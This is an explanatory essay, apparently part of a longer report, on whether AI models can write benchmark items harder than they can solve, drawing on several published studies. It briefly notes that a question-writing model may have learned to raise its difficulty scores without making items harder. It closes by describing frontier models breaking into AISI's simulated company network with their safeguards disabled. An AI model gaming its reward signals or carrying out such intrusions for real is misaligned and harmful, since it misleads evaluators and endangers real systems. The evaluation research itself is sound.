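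The duels, which cost about $2,400 to run in total, still rank models in a sensible order. A rating based on wins, draws and losses had a rank correlation of 0.84 with ARC-AGI-2 (visual reasoning puzzles), 0.77 with GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) and 0.69 with Humanity's Last Exam. But the 18 models range from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, and almost any reasonable test would put those two in the right order. The correlations are therefore weak evidence on whether the hardest puzzles, which the models that wrote them fail, measure anything useful.

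### Harder problems without cold solves in MathDuels

*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write 30 mathematics problems each and solve one another's. Each model wrote a prompt asking for a hard problem in a given field, followed that prompt, then rewrote the problem to make it harder. When any solver's answer differed from the stored one, GPT-5.4 checked whether the problem was well posed and which answer was right. This check excluded 11 of the 570 problems. About 39% of the remaining 559 were solved by every other model, so many problems were too easy to tell the models apart, even with three stages of prompting.

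The stages did make a difference. Xu and colleagues compared them using the four strongest authors, with 432 attempts for each version.

| How the author wrote the problem | Solvers' errors | Solvers' errors with code |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| After writing its own prompt | 9.5% | 6.9% |
| With its own prompt, then hardening | 25.0% | 21.1% |

These errors come from the solvers, not from faults in the problems. The experiment shows that asking a model to make its problem harder works, and that a code tool helps solvers only a little. But models never attempt their own problems in *MathDuels*, so it doesn't measure how often they would fail them.

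It does contain examples of models that stored wrong answers to their own items. Kimi-K2.5 asked how many subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 contain no two numbers that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. This means that any two chosen numbers must be at least three hours apart on a clock face. There is one way to choose no numbers, 12 ways to choose one, 42 to choose two, 40 to choose three and 3 to choose four, which makes 98. Kimi's stored answer was 199. Most of the other models got 98, and the checker replaced Kimi's answer.

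So *MathDuels* keeps problems that *The Token Games* would discard, as long as some solver finds the right answer. An item like Kimi's counts as valid only after other models have supplied the answer. A problem too hard for both its author and all the solvers couldn't enter the benchmark this way.

### Whether good solvers write harder items

The experiments seem to disagree about how closely solving items and writing them are related. Henniger and Poesia found a rank correlation of 0.81 between solving puzzles and winning rounds as the author. Xu and colleagues call the skills partially decoupled. In *League of LLMs*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe a clear decoupling in programming.

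Part of the difference comes from the rule in *The Token Games* that an author wins a round only if its own answer works. Getting that answer right takes problem-solving, which gives good solvers an advantage. Gemini 3 Flash ranked 13th as a solver and 11th as an author, losing about half its rounds as author because its own answers were wrong. It ranked 7th by how often its valid puzzles stumped opponents.

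The next table counts only valid puzzles, which removes this head start. The first figure is published, and the others are calculated from the two papers' results.

| What counts as skill at writing items | Rank correlation with solving |
|---|---|
| *The Token Games*, rounds won as author | 0.81 |
| *The Token Games*, valid puzzles that stumped the opponent | 0.72 |
| *The Token Games*, valid puzzles that stumped three fixed solvers | 0.70 |
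| *MathDuels*, average difficulty of the author's problems | 0.59 |

On valid puzzles alone, the correlation falls about halfway towards the *MathDuels* figure. *MathDuels* penalizes the author much less for a wrong answer. The problem still counts if the checker can repair it, but its difficulty can't count for more than the average difficulty of the problems the author answered correctly.

The remaining gap may not mean much. With 18 or 19 models, a correlation of 0.59 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8, and a correlation of 0.81 could reflect one from about 0.55 to 0.93. Much of the gap also depends on two models in *MathDuels*. Grok-4.20 was the seventh-best solver and the worst author, while Gemini 3 Flash at a low reasoning setting was the worst solver and the eighth-best author. Without those two, the *MathDuels* correlation would be 0.79, though excluding them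 after seeing the results isn't a fair test.

*League of LLMs* offers the weakest evidence of the three. Eight models took turns writing questions and graded each other's answers. In programming, o3-mini was the second-best solver but wrote some of the easiest questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did well at both. But each model wrote only five programming questions, so one unusually easy question could shift its result a lot. The graders also gave marks for readability and organisation as well as correctness, so a low average may not mean that a question was hard. The mathematics half can't measure how hard the questions were, because the graders ranked the answers against each other, and the average rank is the same for easy and hard questions.

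Subject matter probably matters too. A puzzle author who knows some cryptography can reliably make almost any puzzle harder. Mathematics has no such standard trick, so an author has to think of a problem whose structure isn't obvious. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for the number of groups of order 2,024 in which every element of odd order lies in a certain subgroup, and 8 of 19 models solved it. Grok-4.20 set an algebra exercise that needs little more than a textbook formula, and every model solved it. Grok-4.20 could solve far harder problems than that, so its low rating as an author may reflect its choice of problems more than its ability to write them.

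Papers even differ on what counts as a good item. *Ask-E* (2026) rewards an author for a question that a stronger solver can answer and a weaker one can't. A valid question too hard for both would fail by that standard but would earn its author the point in *The Token Games*.

These correlations don't measure how often a model fails its own items. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were the two best solvers in *The Token Games*, with pass rates of 98.9% and 97.6% on other models' puzzles, but GPT-5.4 failed 17.2% of its own valid puzzles and GPT-5.5 failed 4.0%. Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between solving skill and the rate of cold failures is about −0.06. Strong solvers can fail their own puzzles because they write very hard ones, and weak solvers can fail theirs because they are unreliable on easy puzzles.

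## Whether the author's ability caps the difficulty of its items

GPT-5.4 failed to solve about one in six of its own valid puzzles in *The Token Games*, so a model can write items that it doesn't reliably solve. A sceptic can still argue that these failures are slips, and that a model can't write a valid item that is beyond its ability.

### The argument for a ceiling

1. A valid item needs a correct reference answer.
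2. To get a correct answer, somebody has to solve the problem.
3. The author can supply only solutions that it can find.
4. So the author can solve every valid item it writes.

Premise 1 is true almost by definition. A checker could grade proofs of an unsolved conjecture without a stored answer, but nobody would know whether the item has a solution.

Premise 2 is false because a model can get the answer to an item without solving it. For example, it can differentiate a function and ask for the integral of the result, which it already knows. *SciPredict* (2026) asks models to predict the outcomes of scientific experiments. A chemist can get a reference answer for such a question by mixing two substances and recording what happens, without having predicted it. A model could do the same by running a simulation, or by asking about tomorrow's weather and recording it the next day.

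Premise 3 depends on what "can find" means. While writing an item, the author may have more attempts, feedback from failed tests, or a way to split the problem into parts. It can then find a solution that it misses when solving the item without this help.

| How the author gets the answer | Does the ceiling hold? |
|---|---|
| Chooses it first and builds the problem from it | No, if the steps are hard to reverse |
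| Observes it, as in an experiment | No, if the solver can't make the same observation |
| Solves the parts and joins them | Only if the solver can split the item the same way |
| Solves its own finished draft | Yes, at the budget it used for writing |
| Relies on its own judgement | Yes, apart from lucky guesses |

Even when an author can pose problems it can't solve, its ability still limits which problems it can think of and how well it can judge their difficulty and check them. For example, a model that knows nothing about hash functions won't ask solvers to recover a password from its hash, even though hashing a password is easy.

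### Questions that no program can check

Suppose an author wants to test legal advice by asking whether a tenant should sign a long lease. It can partly work backward, by hiding a clause on page 40 that lets the landlord end the lease at a month's notice. The solver has to find the clause, while the author already knows where it is. But whether the tenant should sign anyway depends on the rent, the alternatives and the rest of the lease. The author has to work that out just as the solver does, so the author's ability still caps the difficulty of this part of the item.

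Grading such answers is also difficult. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 models as judges of single responses without a reference answer. The judges' scores changed from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without a reference answer tend to accept too many wrong answers, while judges that rely only on references are limited by any gaps in them. If the author of the lease question missed a good reason to sign, a solver could lose marks for giving that reason.

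In an older study, *From Test-Taking to Test-Making*, Roemmele and Gordon (2024) had 11 open models write questions in the style of COPA, a test of common sense, where an item's validity depends on human judgement. Each question describes an event and asks which of two alternatives is its more plausible cause or result. For example, a girl who received a trophy probably won a spelling bee rather than made a new friend. Each model wrote about 1,000 items, and people checked 300 of them. The table shows five of the models. Guessing would score 50% in the first and last columns.

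| Model | Original items solved | Own items valid | Own valid items solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 97.6% | 46.3% | 98.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 93.8% | 31.0% | 96.7% |
| Phi-2 | 90.2% | 44.0% | 99.2% |
| Falcon-40B | 84.4% | 34.3% | 88.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 53.8% | 11.3% | 50.0% |

Models that solved more of the original items also tended to write more valid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.87 across the 11 models. But even Llama2-70B, which solved nearly all the originals, wrote valid items less than half the time. The hard part is writing the wrong alternative, which should be related to the event without being a likely cause or result. One model offered "he flinched" as the more plausible result of stubbing a toe and "he winced" as the less plausible one, though both are likely.

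The valid items were also easier than the originals. All but one of the models scored 1 to 11 points higher on them. This is consistent with the author's ability limiting the difficulty of its items, but the models are now very old, and a model that writes easy items may still be able to write hard ones.

Falcon-7B is a partial exception to the ceiling. It could barely answer these questions, yet about one in nine of the items it wrote was valid, and it did no better than chance on those valid items. Writing a sentence that plausibly follows another may be easier for such a model than choosing between two labelled options. But people had to pick out the valid items, which Falcon-7B could hardly have done itself.

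### Asking models to make questions harder

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoDiQ*, describe a "generator capacity ceiling", meaning that models struggle to write questions much harder than those they can reliably reason about. They gave each author model 200 easy mathematics and programming questions and asked it to make each one harder over up to eight rounds. Qwen3-32B judged whether each new question was solvable, and the process stopped when a question failed this check or became easier. Some author models got a plain request, and others got a longer prompt with six strategies, such as disguising a theorem or adding constraints.

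The table gives the average difficulty score of the hardest questions that passed the check, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Author | Plain request | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.1 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.4 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.7 | 54.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.5 | 62.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 68.5 | 78.3 |

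Larger Qwen3 models mostly reached harder questions, as the ceiling argument predicts, and better solvers likewise tended to write harder problems in *MathDuels*.

The longer prompt made all nine authors reason for longer, but only five of them wrote harder solvable questions with it. When Peng and colleagues removed the solvability check, the longer prompt raised the scores of all three models they tried. Longer reasoning therefore makes questions look harder, but some of the extra difficulty comes from unsolvable questions. Smaller models in particular produced more unsolvable questions as they added complexity, while GLM-4.6 kept most of its questions solvable.

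Of the roughly 39,000 failures that Peng and colleagues classified, about a third were questions that had become easier, for instance because the author had simplified a constraint. The judge called the rest unsolvable, most often because they lacked information or contradicted themselves. So authors often failed to think of a harder version, even when asked for one.

### A trained 8B author against a 32B one

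Peng and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-8B to write questions, rewarding it for keeping them solvable and making them harder. Its average score was 58.5, compared with 54.8 for Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size. If this result is right, a model's size doesn't determine how hard its questions can be, and training it to write questions can make up for weaker problem-solving. The small setter in VHG, whose integrals challenged larger models, supports the same conclusion.

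But the average combines two scores that disagree. One comes from another language model, Doubao-Seed-1.8, which ranks questions by how hard they look. The other comes from a small network that uses Qwen3-8B's activations (the numbers the model computes as it works) to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer will be right.

| Author, with longer prompt | Ranking by Doubao | Predicted failure of Qwen3-8B | Average |
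|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 58.9 | 58.1 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.0 | 46.5 | 54.8 |
| Trained Qwen3-8B, no solvability check | 52.6 | 72.2 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, no solvability check | 74.6 | 65.0 | 69.8 |

The trained author scores higher only on the predicted difficulty based on Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from. Its rewards also came from difficulty scores of this kind, so it may have learned to write questions that raise these scores without being harder for other models. Without the solvability check, Qwen3-32B has the higher average.

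Neither score measures how often a solver actually fails. This is a serious weakness, because a question can look hard without being hard. One seed question asks how many subsequences of a list of numbers have an odd sum. (A subsequence is any selection of the numbers that keeps their order.) A program can go through the list once, keeping one count of subsequences with odd sums and another of those with even sums. The next version adds conditions on the length and on the remainder when the sum is divided by 3, so the program needs 12 counts. The next two rounds raise that to 120 and then 18,480, but the method hardly changes.

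The judge classified the version with 18,480 counts as unsolvable and rejected it. Solving it for a list of 100,000 numbers takes about 1.8 billion simple steps, too many for the usual time limit in a programming contest, but an ordinary computer could find the answer in seconds or minutes. An evaluator with a longer time limit could have used this version, although it would mostly test whether the solver can do the same thing with more conditions.

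### How well authors judge difficulty

A model that can't tell which of its items are hard may still write hard ones, but it can't reliably select them. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues had models label reading and writing questions as easy, medium or hard for students. GPT-5 at its default setting labelled none of the hard questions as hard and 57% of them as easy. GPT-5.4 correctly labelled fewer than 5% of the hard questions, while the older GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 43%.

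More reasoning made GPT-5's labels worse. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with the real levels was 0.41 at the lowest reasoning setting and 0.20 at the default. ConvBERT, a small language model trained on labelled questions, reached 0.63.

GPT-5's main problem seems to be that it underestimates difficulty. Its labels had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the real levels, not far below GPT-4.1's 0.50 at the default settings. It put the questions in a roughly similar order but called most of them easy. Telling it to play a weak student raised its agreement from 0.14 to 0.43 on a larger set of 1,338 questions. An author would therefore probably do better to compare its items with each other than to label each one separately. Wang and colleagues still advise caution about asking models for items of a particular difficulty.

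*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* found similar problems across four exams. Press reports on the study described a "curse of knowledge", the idea that models are too capable to judge what students find hard. The average rank correlation between models' difficulty ratings and actual difficulty for students was 0.28. It was 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for GPT-4.1.

In the same study, even GPT-5, whose ratings predicted its own mistakes best, scored only 0.67, where guessing scores 0.5. But this is a weak test of self-knowledge, because the researchers showed the models the correct answers and asked how hard the questions were for students, not whether the models themselves would get them wrong.

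Models tend to be overconfident when researchers ask them to predict their own success. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared 12 models' expected and actual success on a set of hard questions. When the models rated their ability to answer, their estimates were 17 to 60 percentage points too high. When they rated the effort an answer would take, the estimates ranged from 6 points too low to 28 points too high. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Barkan and colleagues in which every model tested was overconfident about its own success.

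People may judge the difficulty of some items better than models do. In *SciPredict*, models' difficulty ratings didn't track their accuracy, but human ratings did. On the exams, however, questions students found hard were often easy for models. This may be because models have memorised much of what the exams cover, while neither people nor models can look up the result of an unfamiliar experiment.

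Models may also contain more information about difficulty than their ratings show. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) shows that a simple formula can recover human difficulty ratings from a model's activations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses activations from before a model starts to answer to predict whether it will succeed. The network in *CoDiQ* scored 0.85 at telling Qwen3-8B's right answers from its wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing. Its task was easier than that of the models rating exam questions, though, because its data mixed simple problems with competition problems.

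An author that can measure difficulty doesn't need to be good at judging it. Attempting each item a few times from scratch will show it which ones it tends to fail, and feedback from other solvers helps too. In *The Token Games*, the models writing puzzles could see which of their earlier ones the opponent had solved, and they wrote harder ones as a duel went on. Henniger and Poesia gave the puzzles to three other models, and the weakest model's solve rate was over 10 percentage points lower at the end of a duel than at the start. An author with poor judgement of difficulty can therefore still write hard items, but doing so takes more work.

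### When the checker sets the limit

An author can't easily make up for poor checking by measuring difficulty, because a failed cold solve looks the same whether the item is hard or faulty. In *CoDiQ*, three experts reviewed a sample of questions that the judge had accepted or rejected. They found that about 18% of the accepted questions were faulty and about 10% of the rejected ones were sound. Peng and colleagues found that the judge had rejected sound questions because it couldn't follow them, which they call the "Verifier Paradox". The pipeline therefore discards some of its hardest valid questions. A stronger judge would raise this limit on difficulty, and for integrals a program such as SymPy can replace the judge.

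The most direct evidence that a model checks solutions worst on problems it can't solve is weak, though the idea seems plausible. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* reports a gap in GPT-5's checking performance between problems it could and couldn't solve, but part of that gap comes from sound solutions that it correctly approved. GPT-5 approved 87.4% of the sound solutions but located the first mistake in only 7.4% of the flawed ones.

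If the sound solutions mostly belonged to easier problems, that alone could produce the gap. The grading was probably also flawed, because the study reports that GPT-5 solved only 30.5% of the problems, while Peng and colleagues report 94.4% for the far smaller Qwen3-4B on a sample from the same collection.

*Hallucination Stations* (2025) makes the much stronger claim that language models can neither carry out nor verify tasks that need more computation than the model uses to process its tokens, and that longer reasoning doesn't help. Processing *N* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, takes on the order of *N*²·*d* operations. But this bound applies to a single pass through the model, and a model makes a new pass for every token it writes. It can also hand a calculation to a program. The paper responds that reasoning budgets are too small for many complex tasks, which is a practical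 limit that changes as budgets grow. Even if the claim were right, it would limit checking answers more than writing questions, since a model can write a two-line question about the factors of a 617-digit number.

### Does extra computation exceed the author's ability or use it?

An author that runs programs, writes many drafts and reasons for hours may produce items that it fails in an ordinary attempt from scratch. Its tools are part of the author, so using them doesn't take it beyond its own ability. Time is harder to classify because it depends on how ability is defined. Items that exceed the author's ability are common if ability means success on one short attempt. But almost no item with a checkable answer exceeds what a model could do with unlimited computation, since it could try every possible answer.

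The most useful approach is to give the author more and more computation for the cold solve and measure its pass rate. An author that solves an item in 5% of attempts will usually fail four in a row, but it has a 98% chance of solving the item within 80 attempts if a checker can recognise a right answer. If writing the item took as much computation as those 80 attempts, the author used its ability more heavily when writing than when solving. If its pass rate stays near zero however much computation it gets, as with factoring a product of two large primes, constructing the item gave the author information that more solving could not.

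In *The Token Games*, GPT-5.5 wrote a valid puzzle that stumped its opponent in 38.2% of rounds at its highest reasoning setting and 9.5% at a low one. Most of that difference came from getting its own answers right more often. It wrote about 2.7 times as many valid puzzles at the higher setting, and each valid puzzle was about 1.5 times as likely to stump an opponent.

Writing more drafts gives the author more hard items but doesn't make it easier to tell which ones are sound. Suppose that out of 10,000 drafts, 20 are valid items that the author can't solve and 1,000 are faulty. A check that catches 95% of the faulty drafts and keeps all the valid ones leaves 50 faulty items among the 70 that look too hard for the author. With ten times as many drafts, the author gets 200 good items, but also 500 faulty ones. To separate them, it needs a better check or a way of constructing items that guarantees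 the answer.

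## Whether such items measure an ability the author lacks

Even if the author could detect every faulty draft, the remaining items might not measure the ability an evaluator wants to test. Suppose 200 valid items remain that the author fails however often it tries, and all of them ask for an input that produces a given hash. A successor that solves them can break hash functions, but this doesn't show whether it can debug software, which may be what the evaluator wanted to know.

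### Valid items in an invalid test

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers want to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that the idea comes from psychology, because psychologists wanted to test for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. A test can consist entirely of valid items and still have no construct validity.

Hash items, like the factoring items described earlier, are quick to write and practically impossible to solve. Today's models would all score zero regardless of their skill in biology, software or logical reasoning, so the score measures none of these skills. The author does lack the ability the item requires, but hardly anyone wants to measure that ability.

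Researchers usually check construct validity by comparing scores across tests. Scores on a mathematics test should correlate with scores on other mathematics tests (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other things (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If MATH scores correlate no more strongly with FrontierMath scores than with history trivia scores, both benchmarks may only measure how well models do on benchmarks in general.

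Strong models beat weak ones at nearly everything, so a high correlation with a respected benchmark is easy to get. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.94 between MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects, and ARC, a set of school science questions.

### Three tests for a set of items

An evaluator can put a set of model-written items through three tests.

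1. **Order.** Solvers that are stronger by other evidence do better on the items, in a regular order.
2. **Prediction.** Scores on the items predict results on independent tests that people wrote, or on real work, and predict similar tasks better than dissimilar ones.
3. **Carry-over.** A model that learns to solve the items also gets better at other tasks that need the same ability.

Hash items fail the test of order because every solver scores zero. A quiz on rare words might pass it, since larger models tend to know more words, so the prediction test has to include the comparison with dissimilar tasks. The carry-over test detects items that share a trick, such as three ways of disguising an integral that a setter might keep reusing. A model can learn such a trick without improving at anything else.

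Carry-over is the hardest test to interpret. A model that improves on other tasks after training on the items may only have learned to format its answers or to keep going for longer. Training on the items also means the evaluator can no longer use them to test that model or any model derived from it.

### BenchMaker and the correlation of 0.967

*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive figure for prediction. It presents BenchMaker, a system that has a model write multiple-choice questions from a short description of a subject, for about half a cent each. GPT-4o mini wrote 500 questions for each of 13 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Yuan and colleagues gave both tests to 12 models, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.967.

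Ten of the 12 models have 7 billion parameters or fewer, and some, such as Vicuna-7B, were weak even for their time. The other two are GPT-3.5 turbo and Qwen-Plus. So the result mostly shows that GPT-4o mini can write a test that ranks models weaker than itself. The correlation was already 0.85 when the researchers simply asked GPT-4o mini for questions, without BenchMaker's checks and revisions.

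The correlation also can't validate items that are too hard for all 12 models. If one model scores 40% on a 100-item test and another scores 60%, adding 100 hash items that every model fails lowers their scores to 20% and 30%. Every other model's score halves too, so the correlation with MMLU-Pro stays the same. It would also stay the same if the items they all failed were good research problems or nonsense. Only items that some of the models solve and others don't can affect the correlation, but an evaluator preparing for a successor cares most about items that none of them solve.

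Even below that limit, agreement seems to weaken when the models are stronger. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used BenchMaker again with seven different authors and a pool of 16 models that included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The average correlation with MMLU-Pro was only 0.68. *Silencer* used 50 questions per subject instead of 500, but the total of 650 is still enough to measure a model's score to within about 2 points (one standard error). Sampling error alone would explain the lower correlation only if most of the models scored within a few points of each other.

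Contamination may partly explain why scores on MMLU-Pro don't agree more closely with scores on a new test. A statistical test flagged four of the seven author models as likely to have seen MMLU-Pro questions during training, which would raise their scores on it.

### How published item sets do

The table applies the three tests to BenchMaker and to some of the item sets from earlier sections.

| Item set | Order | Prediction | Carry-over |
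|---|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker | Yes, among mostly small models | 0.967 for mostly small models, 0.68 for a stronger pool | None reported |
| *The Token Games* | Broadly, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 | Rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.84 with three benchmarks | None reported |
| *BenchEvolver* | Broadly, with GPT-5.5 first | Mixed, since the worst model on the original problems came second on the new ones | Small gains on public programming tests |
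| VHG's integrals | Still hard for three larger models | None reported | Clear gains on contest integrals |
| Self-written bugs (Choi and colleagues) | None reported | None reported | Gains on human-made bugs at first, then losses |

None of these sets clearly passes all three tests, though there is some evidence for *BenchEvolver* on each. VHG has the best result on carry-over, but that result is for a 4-billion-parameter model and for integrals similar to the items it trained on. Ratings in *The Token Games* depend on writing puzzles as well as solving them, so they don't measure only how well a model solves the items.

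If every current model fails a set of items, an evaluator can't check whether scores on those items rank models sensibly or predict their results on other work. But the evaluator can try the method with an older author. A model from 2025 could write the items, and the evaluator could keep the valid ones that this model and its contemporaries failed, then give them to the models of 2026. If the scores rank the newer models sensibly and predict their results on other work, the method has worked across one generation. It might still fail on the next one, but this would be far better evidence than a correlation among models that the author already outperforms.

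### Tests that favour their own author

A model will score too high on items it wrote if they suit its own habits. *Silencer* measured this *self-bias* by dividing each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models, both on the model's own test and on a human-written one. On average, the ratio was higher on the model's own test by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model that scores at the average on the human-written mathematics test would therefore score about 10% above average on its own.

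Yuan, Li and colleagues then separated three possible causes. They isolated the effect of style by having models reword human-written questions, and the effect of wrong answers by having models answer human-written questions. They isolated the choice of topics by using the models' own questions with answers from o3-mini, which stood in for human experts. Wrong answers accounted for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that puts a wrong answer in the answer key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test, and the grader marks it as right.

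This bias is worst on the items that are hardest for the author. If the author answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 70%, it will match its own stored answer in 58% of attempts (0.3² + 0.7²). A successor that is right 95% of the time, and otherwise makes the same mistake, will match the stored answer only 32% of the time. The test would rank the better model far below the author. BenchMaker's items are vulnerable to this bias, since a manual check found that 6 of 80 had a wrong answer or no correct option. Most of the bias should disappear where a program supplies or checks the answer.

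A model's writing style can still affect scores when the answers are sound. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write passages in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, translate one another's passages into English and grade the results. Each model ranked itself first. The bias was smaller but still present when an independent scoring program did the grading. The models write these languages badly, and each repeats itself in its own way, which it then translates more easily than the others do. On passages they wrote in English, the bias was small and inconsistent.

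The three models also ranked a group of weaker open models in nearly the same way, with little bias. That supports using a strong model to write tests for weaker ones, as BenchMaker did. The result doesn't cover tests written for a successor, which would be stronger than the model writing them.

Other studies have found no general advantage for the author's family. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) had models from several families write tasks that require online tools, and tested 24 models on 750 of them. On average, models scored only 0.5 points higher on tasks from their own family, but some models had much larger gaps. For example, glm-5.1 solved 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the others. Its overall score of 50.3% implies that its family wrote about 115 of the 750 tasks, too many for a 25-point gap to be luck, but its family may have written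 easier tasks. When the researchers removed each model's own-family tasks, the ranking barely changed, and glm-5.1 dropped from second place to third.

*OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026), a test of wine knowledge with questions from five model families, shows why raw score gaps can mislead. Google's models scored 6 to 10 points lower on questions written by a Google model than on the rest, but those questions were harder for other models too. Anthropic's models scored 9 to 10 points higher on questions written by Claude, which weren't easier for other models, so this gap looks like real bias. OpenAI's models showed no gap.

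The safest approach is to mix items from several model families and also report each model's score without items from its own family, as Kamiński and colleagues did. But this requires models from each family to write items hard enough for the successor. If only one model can, and the successor comes from the same laboratory, removing that family's items would leave none hard enough to test the successor.

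### Items chosen because particular models fail them

Searching for items that current models fail is an efficient way to make a hard test, but the items may reflect those models' quirks. *AutoBencher* deliberately searches for such items. GPT-4 proposes topics, writes questions about them from Wikipedia articles, and tests another model on the questions without the articles. It then proposes topics that should be harder. The system scores each topic by adding up its difficulty, how far apart the models' scores are, and what Li and colleagues call novelty.

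The system predicts each model's score on the new questions from its scores on existing benchmarks, and novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the predicted and actual scores. A topic therefore scores higher on novelty the less the two rankings agree, which is almost the reverse of the test of prediction. The best models were 22% less accurate on the resulting datasets than on human-written benchmarks such as MMLU, and the model rankings agreed 27% less with earlier rankings.

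Both approaches can make sense, depending on what an evaluator wants to know. *AutoBencher* found that Gemini Pro, which did well on earlier history tests, scored lower on questions about Fordism (the system of mass production associated with Henry Ford) than some 7-billion-parameter models. Google would want to know about that gap. But a later Gemini could score far higher on these questions because its training data included more about Fordism, and an evaluator would be wrong to read the rise as better historical reasoning.

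Some apparent gaps are also due to chance. If a model knows the answers to 80% of questions on every topic, and the search tries 40 topics with 20 questions each, there is about a 73% chance that the model will score 60% or less on at least one topic. Retesting the model with new questions on the same topic will reveal such false gaps. A gap that is real but narrow will persist, because the model will fail the new questions too.

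To find out whether items are hard only for the models used in the search, an evaluator must test them on other models. *BenchEvolver* has the better evidence here, since the pass rates of six other models fell about as far as those of the two that selected the items. But all eight are language models of the same generation, trained on much the same text, and they may share weaknesses that a successor won't have.

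Keeping only the questions that every model fails removes those that are hard because of one model's quirks, but it also raises the share of defective questions. Khudov reviewed the 97 wine questions that none of 16 model configurations could answer and found 54 defective and 9 doubtful, so only 34 stayed in the test.

### A ladder of tasks for dangerous capabilities

Construct validity matters most when a test is used to warn of danger. Laboratories and government institutes test whether new models could do serious harm, for example through cyberattacks, and they want to predict this ability before a model has it. They therefore need a series of tasks that get harder by requiring more of the dangerous ability.

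OpenAI's definition of its "Critical" level for cybersecurity gives an idea of what the hardest tasks in such a series have to look like. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The tasks therefore have to get harder through better defences, less human help or less specific instructions. Making a puzzle harder by using bigger numbers does none of these things, even if every model fails it.

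Harder tests of single skills aren't enough either. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that such tests examine skills in isolation, while real attacks join dozens of steps across many machines. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, found that the model scored 100% on two groups of single-skill tasks and 52% on a third, but didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. If an attack needs all of these skills together, the weakest one sets the limit. An author could then write excellent, harder tasks for the two groups with perfect scores, but progress on them would give little warning of a successful attack.

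So someone has to work out which skills a threat requires before anyone writes the items. METR had models design whole evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, which suggests that people still do this part better. A model could more plausibly fill in parts of a series of increasingly difficult tasks that experts have planned, for instance by building variants of a simulated network with different defences. Experts would then have to confirm that each variant is harder for the intended reason and not because the model misconfigured something.

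### Zero Energy

AISI's tests of this kind are *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model has to take over. AISI says human experts built its earlier ranges around a planned chain of weaknesses. This is backward construction, because the builders knew a solution before any model tried.

The newest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The work took five months. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, as Engadget reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

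*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429.

Zero Energy has much better construct validity than a hash item. It tests something close to what the threat requires, and stronger models did better on it. But it gave no early warning, because success went straight from never to always. One of AISI's earlier ranges has 32 steps, and AISI reported both the average number a model completed (22 for Claude Mythos Preview) and how often it finished. The average can show progress even if a model never finishes. For an evaluator preparing for a successor, these partial results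 may be more useful than a harder final goal.

A range without a planted route is more realistic, but nobody has a reference answer for it. If both Astra models had failed, AISI couldn't have told from the failures whether the network was too hard for them or impossible to break into. An author that plants a route knows that the network can be broken into, but solvers may learn to look for planted routes.

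A setup error also made the range easier by giving the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so the results don't show whether the models could have got in from outside. There were no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. AISI plans two starting positions for the next version, one outside the network and one inside, which would let it measure getting in separately from what a model can do afterwards.
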